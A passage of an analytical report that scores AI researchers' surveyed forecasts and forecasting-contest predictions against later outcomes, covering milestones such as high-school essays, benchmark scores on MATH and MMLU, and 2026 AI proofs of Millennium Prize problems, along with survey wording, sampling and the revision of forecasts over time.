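Both columns suggest that the forecasts were not much too early or too late overall. But rounding makes a forecast jump whenever its date crosses a threshold, and without those jumps, shifting the forecasts by a fifth in either direction barely changes the score. Levermore concluded that his result is slight evidence against estimates more than 1.5 times nearer or further than the researchers' own, which seems about as much as 32 tasks can support.

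The evidence that researchers knew which tasks would come first is weaker than Levermore's post suggests. When he shuffled the dates among the tasks, the score rose to 0.31, which he took as a slight sign that the researchers had the order right. But he shuffled them only once, and the result was worse than average. With his rounding, all possible shuffles average 0.27, and about one in nine scores at least as well as the real forecasts.

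The researchers expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be achieved, an average chance of 29% per task. Giving every task that same 29% chance would have scored 0.22, so the researchers' judgments about particular tasks added almost no accuracy beyond what their average provided.

About 70% of the total penalty came from six tasks that Levermore's rounding puts at 10% but that AI had managed: making a video from a photograph, transcribing speech, writing good Python code, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no settled answer, and explaining its own moves in a game. Grouping the tasks by subject shows why the expected total was still right. The groups are again this report's own, as are the expected numbers, which are calculated from the straight lines.

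| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Expected | Managed, in Levermore's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, writing and code | 8 | 2.2 | 6 |
| Translation and speech | 6 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Images and video | 3 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Robots | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Music | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Mathematics and physics | 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| All | 32 | 9.2 | 10 |

The researchers greatly underestimated progress on answering questions, writing and coding, and overestimated it on games, so the two errors nearly cancelled out. Levermore noticed the same pattern and added that robotics had also progressed more slowly than the researchers expected. None of the three robot tasks had been achieved, but this is weak evidence because the forecasts implied an expected number of less than one.

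Levermore acknowledges that some of these judgements are debatable. He was 90% confident that AI had managed between 7 and 15 of the tasks. Games are especially hard to judge because the survey asked whether a lab *could* do something within a year. The researchers put a 90% chance on AI winning at Angry Birds, a mobile phone game, within six years. If no program had publicly done so by 2023, the task may have been too hard, or no rich lab may have wanted to spend a year on it.

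The school essay is another doubtful case. Levermore marked it as not yet done, three months after ChatGPT came out. If he had marked it as done, the researchers' score would have worsened from 0.21 to 0.24, the same change as moving all 32 dates a fifth sooner. The effect is that large because his rounding puts their forecast for the essay at only 10%, while a straight line between their answers gives 38%.

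### The round just before ChatGPT

AI Impacts ran the second round of its survey in mid-2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Soon after, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that the 2022 forecasts were less accurate than those from 2016. For example, the researchers had expected it to take years for AI to write an essay for a high-school history class, or to beat an expert at answering open-ended factual questions of the kind people look up on Google. According to the post, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

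The 2016 respondents predicted the essay milestone much more accurately than the new group surveyed in 2022, even though they were further from it. Their median forecast was seven years, which pointed to mid-2023, a few months after GPT-4. The 2022 respondents still thought the milestone was years away when it was close.

Two milestones from a long list could be reached earlier than forecast by chance, and the post picked these two because they were early. A proper score would also count the tasks that hadn't been achieved by the same date. Chance is a less convincing explanation here because both milestones involve language, where the 2016 respondents had also underestimated the pace of progress. But their similarity also makes them closer to one piece of evidence than two.

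Prominent researchers described the same surprise. Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks helped found the current approach to AI, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that the leap to systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, said he used to think that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away. These recollections agree with the forecasts that people wrote down beforehand, but can't replace them.

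### Forecasts that fall due in 2028

By the third round, in October 2023, respondents had been able to use ChatGPT for almost a year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that their combined forecasts gave AI at least a 50% chance of doing each of several tasks by 2028: building a payment-processing website from scratch, making a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician, and downloading a large language model and training it further without help.

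These forecasts can't fail until the end of 2028, so scoring them now falls into the early-resolution trap. If each task had exactly a 50% chance of being achieved by then, with the same chance each year until it was achieved, AI should already be able to do about a third of such tasks by late 2026. So if an AI system can already do one of the three, that alone doesn't show that the researchers were too cautious.

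Song forecasts can be compared between survey rounds. In 2016, the median forecast was ten years, or 2026, for both producing a Taylor Swift song and producing a top-forty hit. In the 2023 survey, the median for a similar task fell between 2023 and 2028. The two groups agreed to within a few years, even though language models had changed much of the field in between.

### The 2016 forecasts after ten years

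By the summer of 2026, ten years after the first round, 13 of its 32 median dates had passed and another 15 were falling due. The researchers had therefore given 28 of the tasks at least an even chance of being achieved by then. Adding up the probabilities, using the same straight-line estimates as before, gives about 18 expected arrivals.

This report's own tally to compare with that number is a minimum of eleven tasks. It includes Levermore's ten and the school essay, since Planned Obsolescence reports that GPT-4 does well even in college classes. Two mathematical tasks are in dispute. Levermore judged the other 19 still out of reach in February 2023, but that judgement is too old to settle what AI can do now, especially in translation, speech and music. The researchers' total is right again if AI can now do seven of these 21 disputed or unchecked tasks, but if it can do fifteen, they predicted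 much slower progress than occurred.

The expected total also depends on which answers a scorer uses. The survey's other format asked directly for the chance that a task would be feasible within ten years. Those ten years have now passed, so these answers can also be scored, without filling in a curve. But the two formats gave different results. For the top-forty song, the ten-year median implies a 50% chance by 2026, while the direct answer was 27.5%.

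A few individual tasks are more informative than the total. The dates below are the median forecasts from 2016 for each level of confidence, converted to calendar years.

| Task | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well as a person | 2018 | 2022 | 2026 | Not done by February 2023 |
| Earn high marks for a high-school essay | 2018 | 2023 | 2031 | Done by 2023 |
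| Beat a person in a 5 km race | 2021 | 2026 | 2036 | Not done by February 2023 |
| Assemble any LEGO | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | Not done by February 2023 |
| Win the Putnam competition | 2031 | 2051 | 2071 | Disputed |
| Generate and prove top theorems | 2026 | 2066 | 2106 | Proofs in 2026, the rest disputed |

By a strict standard, no AI has won the Putnam yet, because Axiom's program went over the exam time on four of the 2025 problems. Even so, it seems very unlikely that AI will need until 2051. The researchers gave only a 10% chance of a win by 2031, and Axiom's program came this close in 2025.

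AI has made much more obvious progress on one of the theorem task's two parts. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Noga Alon of Princeton calls it arguably the best-known problem in its branch of geometry. In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that the company's Claude model had found a counterexample to another famous conjecture. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a set of unsolved problems for testing AI, treats such results as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics.

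But people had posed all of these problems. The 2016 task also required AI to generate the theorems, and it is unclear who would judge whether a machine had chosen a good one. For the same reason, the program that proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996 did not settle Simon's forecast. Over 20 mathematicians spoke to Understanding AI in July 2026, and a fair number said AI had helped their own research only in limited ways.

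If the proofs alone are enough, the task was achieved about 40 years before the median forecast, right at the date by which the researchers had given it a 10% chance. One such event does not by itself discredit the forecasts. The Putnam would be a second such event, although the two tasks are closely related.

The researchers expected a machine to fold laundry 44 years before one could find and prove top theorems, but laundry was already a year late by Levermore's date. Its 90% date arrived in 2026. His judgment on the three robot tasks may well be out of date, so those tasks don't yet count as failures at ten years. Comparing errors in years would also be biased against the mathematics forecasts, because the error for an overdue milestone grows by a year every year, while the full error for an early one is known as soon as it is reached. After ten years, a forecast of 5.5 years can be at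 most 4.5 years too soon, while a forecast of 50 years can already be 40 years too late.

### An open problem by 2054

In its 2024 round, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Only one of the seven Millennium problems had been solved by then. The median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

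OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, on 8 September 2026, 21 months after the survey. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a 165-page proof that it can. As many as 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked at once for about 88 hours, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*. OpenAI then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

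The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set the model on all six remaining prize problems on 1 September, and that its researcher Noam Brown said afterwards, "We didn't expect it to solve any." So surveying more people from the leading labs in 2024 probably wouldn't have improved the forecasts much.

Sources differ on whether the problem counts as solved. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) accepts the result in its headline but notes that it was controversial. In late October Todd wrote that AI "seems to have" solved the problem and that formal validation could take several years. The Clay Institute requires a solution to have been in a suitable publication for at least two years and to have won general acceptance from mathematicians. OpenAI says it won't claim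 the prize.

The Lean version makes a mistake in the reasoning much less likely, but Lean checks only the statement it is given, so mathematicians still have to confirm that this statement is the problem they meant. The Clay Institute poses Navier–Stokes in four versions, and OpenAI claims the two that amount to a disproof, in which a smooth outside force drives the fluid. In November Anthropic released another machine-checked result, in the theory of computation, and acknowledged in its paper that only AI readers had judged whether the formal statements matched the mathematical claims, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). At the end of that month, VentureBeat was still describing the Navier–Stokes result as a claim.

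There is also a dispute about how much of the work the model did itself. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using AI tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on their drafts, and says he got no answer. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its AI agents saw the pair's work before it was public, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

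A second prize problem soon provided a better-checked test. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was about 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library certified the statement and the proof the next day, after running several independent checkers. The checkers were written in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Other mathematicians have since cut the proof to roughly 76,000 lines, and VentureBeat reports that this version has also passed independent checks.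 The Clay Institute still lists the problem as open, because ordinary peer review takes far longer.

The Riemann proof has stronger outside confirmation than the Navier–Stokes one, but a mathematician worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which implies that he was still contributing before that. On any ordinary reading, AI reached the milestone about 28 years before the median forecast of 2054. The forecast could still be called unresolved if AI had to do everything alone and mathematicians had to have accepted the result in the usual way, but that standard seems too strict.

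Even odds by 2054 imply about a 4% chance within the first 21 months, if the chance is the same every year. Anyone who expected AI to keep improving would have put less of the probability in the early years and given an even lower figure. Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, had given 7% by the end of 2027, almost exactly what the same assumption implies for that date.

It is also the most striking miss on a long list, and long lists produce some striking misses by chance. If each of 39 unrelated tasks had a 4% chance of arriving this early, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 80%. But the errors in mathematics count against chance as the explanation. In 2016 researchers also placed the Putnam and theorem proving decades too far away, and they were still making the same error with mathematics eight years later, after language models had already surprised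 them once.

Mathematicians dispute how much the milestone means. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a letter about the race to solve famous problems. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* quotes their view that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

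## Surveys of AI researchers: how wording, sampling and time change the answers

Analysts can't yet check forecasts of human-level AI against events, but they can check them against the forecaster's other answers. If two questions describe the same event, a consistent forecaster gives the same date for both. If she has also made full use of what she knows, nobody should be able to predict which way she will next revise her probabilities. If she fails either test, some of her answers are wrong, but the test doesn't show which. AI Impacts built the first test into its surveys by giving different versions of a question to randomly assigned groups of respondents, and it has now repeated the survey often enough to attempt the second.

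### Every task and every job

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. It defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour (FAOL) as the point when they could do so for every occupation. Both definitions cover what machines could do, whether or not employers adopt them, and exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

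| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 |

(The HLMI dates and the last FAOL date are from Portfolio. The earlier FAOL dates are from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which puts HLMI at 2060 in the 2022 round.)

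High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor (FAOL) means they can do every job. Because jobs consist of tasks, FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Researchers in every survey round instead put FAOL more than half a century after HLMI, so their forecasts get the order wrong as well as the distance.

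*Thousands of AI Authors* doesn't explain the gap but notes two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents also had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, then think of a job likely to be among the last to go. The second difference seems the more promising explanation. Respondents would have to expect a great deal of disruption for the first to add 56 years, whereas thinking about a job that is especially hard to automate could easily lead them to name a later date.

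The 2023 round also produced a third estimate. Respondents said how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, and the researchers extrapolated from that rate. For example, if a respondent thought her area had covered 40% of the distance in ten years, the remaining 60% would take another 15. The median estimate was 19 years, close to the 24 for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL. This only modestly supports the earlier date, because each respondent described a single area, and machines can't do everything until the slowest area reaches human level.

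Reviewers can also confuse these definitions. Sarma and colleagues report the gap between HLMI and FAOL, but describe HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and it sets an easier goal than the one AI Impacts asked about.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts randomly assigns some respondents to name years for set probabilities and others to name probabilities for set years, so the two groups should hold much the same beliefs. In 2016, respondents who named years gave a median of 40 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, while those who named probabilities gave a median chance of 30% within 40 years.

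Later surveys found the same effect. In 2023, respondents asked to name a year put even odds 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for a probability implied 34 years. In a similar survey in late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found that asking for years shortened the predicted wait by 57%. People may be reluctant to name very distant years or give very high probabilities, which would make predictions earlier in the first format and later in the second.

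Levermore found that the effect of question format varied across the narrow tasks in the 2016 round, so multiplying every date by the same number wouldn't remove it. In the answers from people who named years, 28 tasks had at least an even chance of arriving within ten years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that round, averages over both formats and counts only 20.

AI Impacts combines the answers from the two formats into a single date. This is a reasonable compromise, but it averages answers that contradict each other, and the correct date may not lie between them.

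The combined date also depends on how analysts fit and merge the individual curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both steps require judgement calls. Zhang and colleagues merged the 2016 answers by taking the median of the curves' parameters, where the original paper had averaged the probabilities, and got 2058 instead of 2061. They also warn that the usual gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, although some respondents may think HLMI will never arrive.

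The choice between median and mean can change a survey's forecast by decades. Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), let people choose any year up to 5000. The median year for a 50% chance is 2040, but the mean is 2081 because a few very distant answers raise it.

Individual forecasts vary widely around each of these dates. *2022 AI expert survey results*, a post about the second round, plots the individual curves and notes that for almost any year and probability, some respondent roughly agrees. The 2023 round had nearly four times as many respondents, which made the estimate of the average more precise, but they agreed with one another no more than before.

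### How the date should move

The second test is about revisions. A researcher's probability for a fixed deadline may go up or down over time, but she should expect her future probability to equal her present one on average. If she gives HLMI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040 but expects to say 40% a year from now, she already has a reason to say 40%.

The date at which a forecaster gives even odds, however, should move later as long as HLMI has not arrived, unless other news moves it earlier. The 2016 paper's combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45, or by 2061. After nine years without HLMI, a forecaster has to discard that first 10%. Her new even-odds date is halfway through the remaining 90%, where the original curve reaches 55%. Based on a gamma curve through the two published points, the date should have moved from 2061 to about 2067 by 2025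 if the only news was that HLMI hadn't arrived.

If the chance of reaching a milestone were the same every year, the predicted date would move one year later with each year that passed without reaching it. So the fact that forecasts stay about 20 years ahead, as I. J. Good's did, isn't evidence that they are wrong, though they may be.

The forecasts of AI Impacts' respondents moved the other way, from 2061 to 2042. The predicted distance to HLMI fell by 27 years in about eight and a half years, or more than three years for every year that passed. The predicted date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 12 years earlier between mid-2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, and another 5 years earlier by December 2024.

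Sampling probably doesn't explain the large drop. AI Impacts recruited from more venues in 2023, but researchers from the original two conferences gave similar answers to the others. Wording can't explain it either, because both rounds used both question formats, and even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was below the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

A drop that size doesn't prove that the earlier forecasts were biased. Suppose a forecaster gives HLMI a 38% chance of arriving by 2050. She thinks there is a 25% chance of a breakthrough in the next few years, which would raise her figure to 65%, and a 75% chance of no breakthrough, which would lower it to 29%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 38%, so her forecast is consistent. If the breakthrough comes, she revises by 27 points, and an observer who sees only that history may conclude that she had been far too cautious.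 To show bias, he would need many revisions in the same direction, driven by different news.

The two successive drops after the arrival of ChatGPT are closer to one surprise than two. The second might mean that researchers were slow to absorb the first, which would be a fault, but it might just as well reflect new progress during 2024. Four survey rounds are too few to tell which explanation is right.

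Other dates have moved in both directions. The forecast for FAOL moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, and then moved earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors* compares forecasts for 18 narrow tasks with those from 2016 and finds that 15 had moved later and only 3 earlier. That is roughly what should happen to tasks that haven't yet been achieved, though AI Impacts kept asking about some that AI could arguably do already. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for HLMI moved more than a decade earlier, but forecasts for the narrow tasks moved only one year earlier on average, because most were already too close to move much more.

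Longer comparisons also show no steady trend. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave 2040 in 2012–13, about two decades earlier than the date AI Impacts' respondents gave in 2016. The older survey's easier goal explains part of the gap, and its sample, which included people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, may also have contributed. Zhang and colleagues, who knew of 19 surveys going back to 1972, noted that most gave dates between 2035 and 2050, but that most since 2016 gave dates between 2040 and 2070. A reader in 2021 who extrapolated that trend would have expected the next survey to give even later dates.

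### Asking the same people again

Forecasts may change between survey rounds because researchers changed their minds or because different researchers replied. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2019 to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to the same person's earlier forecasts.

The group's date for a 50% chance of HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076 in about three and a third years, roughly four times the slippage that a constant yearly chance would produce. If the change was real, these researchers had become more pessimistic three years before the field as a whole moved sharply the other way. But it wasn't statistically significant, and with 49 people a few strong opinions could have caused it.

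A fresh sample of 289 researchers, surveyed at the same time, gave a date of 2060, compared with 2058 in the 2016 survey when calculated the same way. These similar dates may not mean that opinion was stable, because, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes, Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI. The new definition required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That should be much easier to meet than the 2016 definition, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply. The similar dates could mean that researchers had become more pessimistic, or that they answer based on a general idea of "human-level AI" and pay little attention to the definition. The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts shows that researchers do respond to wording,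 though not always in a logically consistent way.

Some forecasts changed between surveys. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. Those surveyed in 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, gave it the same chance by 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that new language models may have caused the change.

### Who replies

In 2016, 21% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied. The response rate was about 20% for Zhang and colleagues in 2019, 15% for AI Impacts in 2023, and about 10% in the 2024 round.

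A low response rate distorts a survey's results only if nonrespondents would have answered differently. In a comment on Katja Grace's post about the 2023 round, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly argued that researchers unworried about AI's risks might never open the survey. AI Impacts found that most groups replied at similar rates. Another reader thought that correcting for the differences would change little, except that the true spread of opinion is probably wider than the published one, because women were both less likely to reply and more uncertain.

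Checks like these are reassuring about the traits an analyst can look up. The 2016 paper found that respondents and non-respondents differed little in seniority. Zhang and colleagues found that their respondents had somewhat weaker publication records and were more likely to work at universities, but saw no sign of serious bias. However, researchers of the same age, sex and rank can disagree completely about AI, and no public record shows what the 90% who did not respond think.

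Forecasts differ widely depending on where researchers studied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 for those who took it in North America. The difference was in the same direction in 2022 and 2023. Zhang and colleagues found that the Asian group predicted waits 49% shorter, but once they accounted for the format of the question, only the format had a significant effect. A headline date therefore depends partly on how many people from each region reply. Among the 2016 respondents whom Zhang and colleagues contacted again, 14% of those who answered had an Asian first degree, compared with 29% of those who didn't, which is one more reason to distrust the panel's date of 2076.

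Having so few respondents from the leading AI companies probably makes the survey's dates later. Portfolio notes that in another survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the median expert expected much less progress than the heads of those companies. The survey may also be biased towards earlier dates, since Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers can over-represent people who are optimistic about their own field. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say whether they cancel out.

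The 2024 answers also predate the mathematical proofs of 2026. Researchers may now say 2035 or so, as extending the trend would suggest, but the last few revisions are weak evidence that they do.

### A share reported as a probability

The people who run a survey can also misread its questions. LEAP (unrelated to the proof-writing system of that name) described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI up to 2030. It asked its experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would pick "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of the previous five years. The average expert answered 23%, but LEAP's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), originally presented this as the chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

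Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the mistake, and titotal, a pseudonymous writer there, explained why it matters. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to say it happened if it does, and 20% to say so if it doesn't. The average share she expects is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. LEAP scores her by squared error, so her best answer is 36%, even though she believes the chance is 23%. If LEAP scored by the absolute size of the error, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares.

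Readers also cannot infer an expert's view of progress from her answer. An expert who answers 50% may think that rapid progress has an even chance of occurring and that the panel will unanimously recognise it if it does, or she may think that the panellists will answer at random whatever happens.

titotal doubts that many people worked any of this out. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and gave no reminder at the end of what it was asking. The report itself had confused three versions, since a footnote described the question as the probability that panellists would choose each scenario. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said that he had misread it. So the 23% probably mixes answers to different questions, and nobody knows in what proportions.

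The LEAP team corrected the wording in three places but defended the design. It can count the panel's votes in 2030, but it couldn't score a direct question about progress because people may disagree about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that asking about the panel keeps people's own views out of the answer, since someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what colleagues will say. Karger also said that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings because each rested on several pieces of evidence.

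titotal accepts that last point, and the case for questions that can be scored is a good one. But it supports adding such a question, not leaving out the direct one. titotal proposes asking experts for their own probability of rapid progress, then for the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer, and then for the share of panellists who would choose it if progress really were rapid. The last two could be scored in 2030, and the first would show what the experts believe.

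Bouchard also complains that even the "slow" scenario is ambitious, which correcting the report doesn't address. In that scenario, household robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030, while Metaculus forecasters expect a reliable general household robot in mid-2032. The comparison is inexact because the two descriptions differ. But panellists who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes had no option that matched their view, and seeing three ambitious scenarios together may have made the fastest one seem more likely than it would have on its own.

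## Forecasting contests on benchmark scores

Organisers of forecasting contests often ask about benchmarks because the best score on a published test by a certain day is much harder to dispute than whether progress was "rapid". They can set dozens of questions at once, most of which can be scored within a year or two. Entrants usually submit a full probability distribution, so a scorer can check their ranges as well as their medians. Some contests also pay for accuracy. But most entrants aren't AI researchers, so the results are better evidence of how predictable benchmark scores are than of how well experts predict them.

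### Competition mathematics on Hypermind

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a website where people win money for accurate forecasts. Entrants predicted the best score any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. One was MATH, a set of problems from competitions for strong high-school students. The best system had scored 6.9% on it, while computer-science undergraduates had scored between 40% and 90%. Another was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams on subjects from high-school to professional level. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44% when researchers introduced the test in 2020, and guessing scores about 25%. The other two tested how well systems recognise videos and how well they recognise images altered to fool them.

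Between 60 and 70 people took part. Anyone could sign up, although Planned Obsolescence describes the entrants as superforecasters. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize fund covering all four years, so the average entrant could expect about $20 per question. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the entrants' median forecasts with the first year's results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
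|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both above the forecasters' 90% ranges. If such ranges are well calibrated and the questions are independent, at least two of four results will fall outside them about 5% of the time. The chance was probably somewhat higher here, because advances in language models raised both scores.

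On MATH, the forecasters predicted a top score of 12.7% for June 2022 and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. Their median for June 2025 was just over 50%. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% on the day the 2022 question came due. According to Steinhardt's later account, the best score before Minerva was about 7%, so the 12.7% forecast would have been too high if the deadline had been a day earlier. When scores jump like this, it is hard to judge a forecast from one deadline. The clearer mistake was that the forecasters' ranges left almost no chance of a jump.

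The contest's design may partly explain the errors. The prizes were small, and Hypermind limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, gave a 40% chance that a less restrictive interface would have put the MMLU result inside his 90% range. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026 with no limit on the width of its distribution. The group gave only about a 25% chance that the 2026 score would be higher than the one actually reached in 2022.

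Steinhardt concluded that progress really had been surprising, and that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the entrants. He had called the entrants' MATH forecasts surprisingly high in 2021, and he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. His conclusion about the typical researcher is an informed guess, because he had no written forecasts from other researchers. It fits the AI Impacts surveys, in which researchers placed harder mathematical milestones decades too far away.

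### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, along with his reasons. The best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions, according to his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the same day were a little more optimistic than his, and he judged them slightly better.

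Hypermind's forecasters did badly again on MMLU, despite having an extra month of information. In July their median was 72.5%, and Steinhardt pointed out publicly that combining the methods of two existing models should already give 74.2%. The MMLU result was far above their range, though the MATH result was within their range for that benchmark. One entrant suspected that the Hypermind crowd was less informed than the others. He also asked whether its figures included forecasts from 2021 that nobody had updated, which would make the comparison unfair to people who had kept their forecasts current. Steinhardt ranked the Hypermind group last, behind both the experts and the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which had asked about the same benchmarks.

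Steinhardt had written down his reasons, so he could check those too. He had listed several improvements that might raise the MATH score, and most of them happened. But he had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data, and that a new record-setting model might have less training in mathematics than the previous one.

The contest's rules also affected the result, so forecasters had to predict which scores the rules would exclude as well as what AI could do. The paper that reported the record MATH score also described a method that scored about ten points higher, but that method used training data the rules excluded. Weeks after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code reached 84.3%, which wouldn't have counted either because the original competitions ban calculators.

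Steinhardt thinks experts did better in the second year partly because they made formal forecasts for a small reward, whereas he had earlier relied on hallway conversations. Experts who volunteer forecasts may also know more than those who don't. He notes that he had only two questions to judge from.

### Opposite errors on Metaculus

Open Philanthropy commissioned a much larger set of questions from Metaculus in 2019. It also paid Hypermind $121,124 to collaborate on the tournament, according to Good Ventures' *Hypermind* (2021). Members of the public competed on Metaculus for prize money, and 25 to 100 of them forecast each question. They predicted benchmark scores, computing power, the number of new papers in particular areas of AI, and economic figures such as the market value of technology companies.

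By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously, and Prieto scored the site's combined forecast for each as it stood when the question closed. Fast progress doesn't make questions about a quantity on a fixed date resolve early, so scoring only these 69 shouldn't overrepresent fast progress, but it does leave out most of the longest-range forecasts.

The results were spread evenly enough across the forecast distributions that Prieto found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress. But when he separated the four kinds of question, he saw that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and publications. They also slightly overestimated the economic figures, but chance could explain that error.

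The errors disappeared from the pooled figure because high positions on benchmark questions offset low positions on the others. Opposite errors about language and games similarly cancelled out in AI Impacts' 2016 survey.

The difference between benchmarks and the other categories was statistically significant in Prieto's main test. But that test assumes the questions are independent, and the same few language models raised several benchmark scores at once, so it overstates the strength of the evidence.

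Prieto also doubts that the overestimates reveal much about AI. Some questions concerned the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations. Some of the top machines don't have the graphics chips that AI developers use. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend on when conferences set their deadlines. These questions are a poor way to measure AI's effects outside of tests, though his results could mean that those effects lag behind its surprisingly good test performance. Most of the questions also came due before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after.

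When forecasters overestimated results, their ranges were too narrow. In well-calibrated forecasts, results fall between the 10th percentile and the median four times as often as they fall below the 10th percentile. In the tournament, more results fell below the 10th percentile than between it and the median.

The forecasts had a mean log score of 0.70, and about 70% of them beat the baseline score of zero, which even a perfect forecaster wouldn't beat every time.

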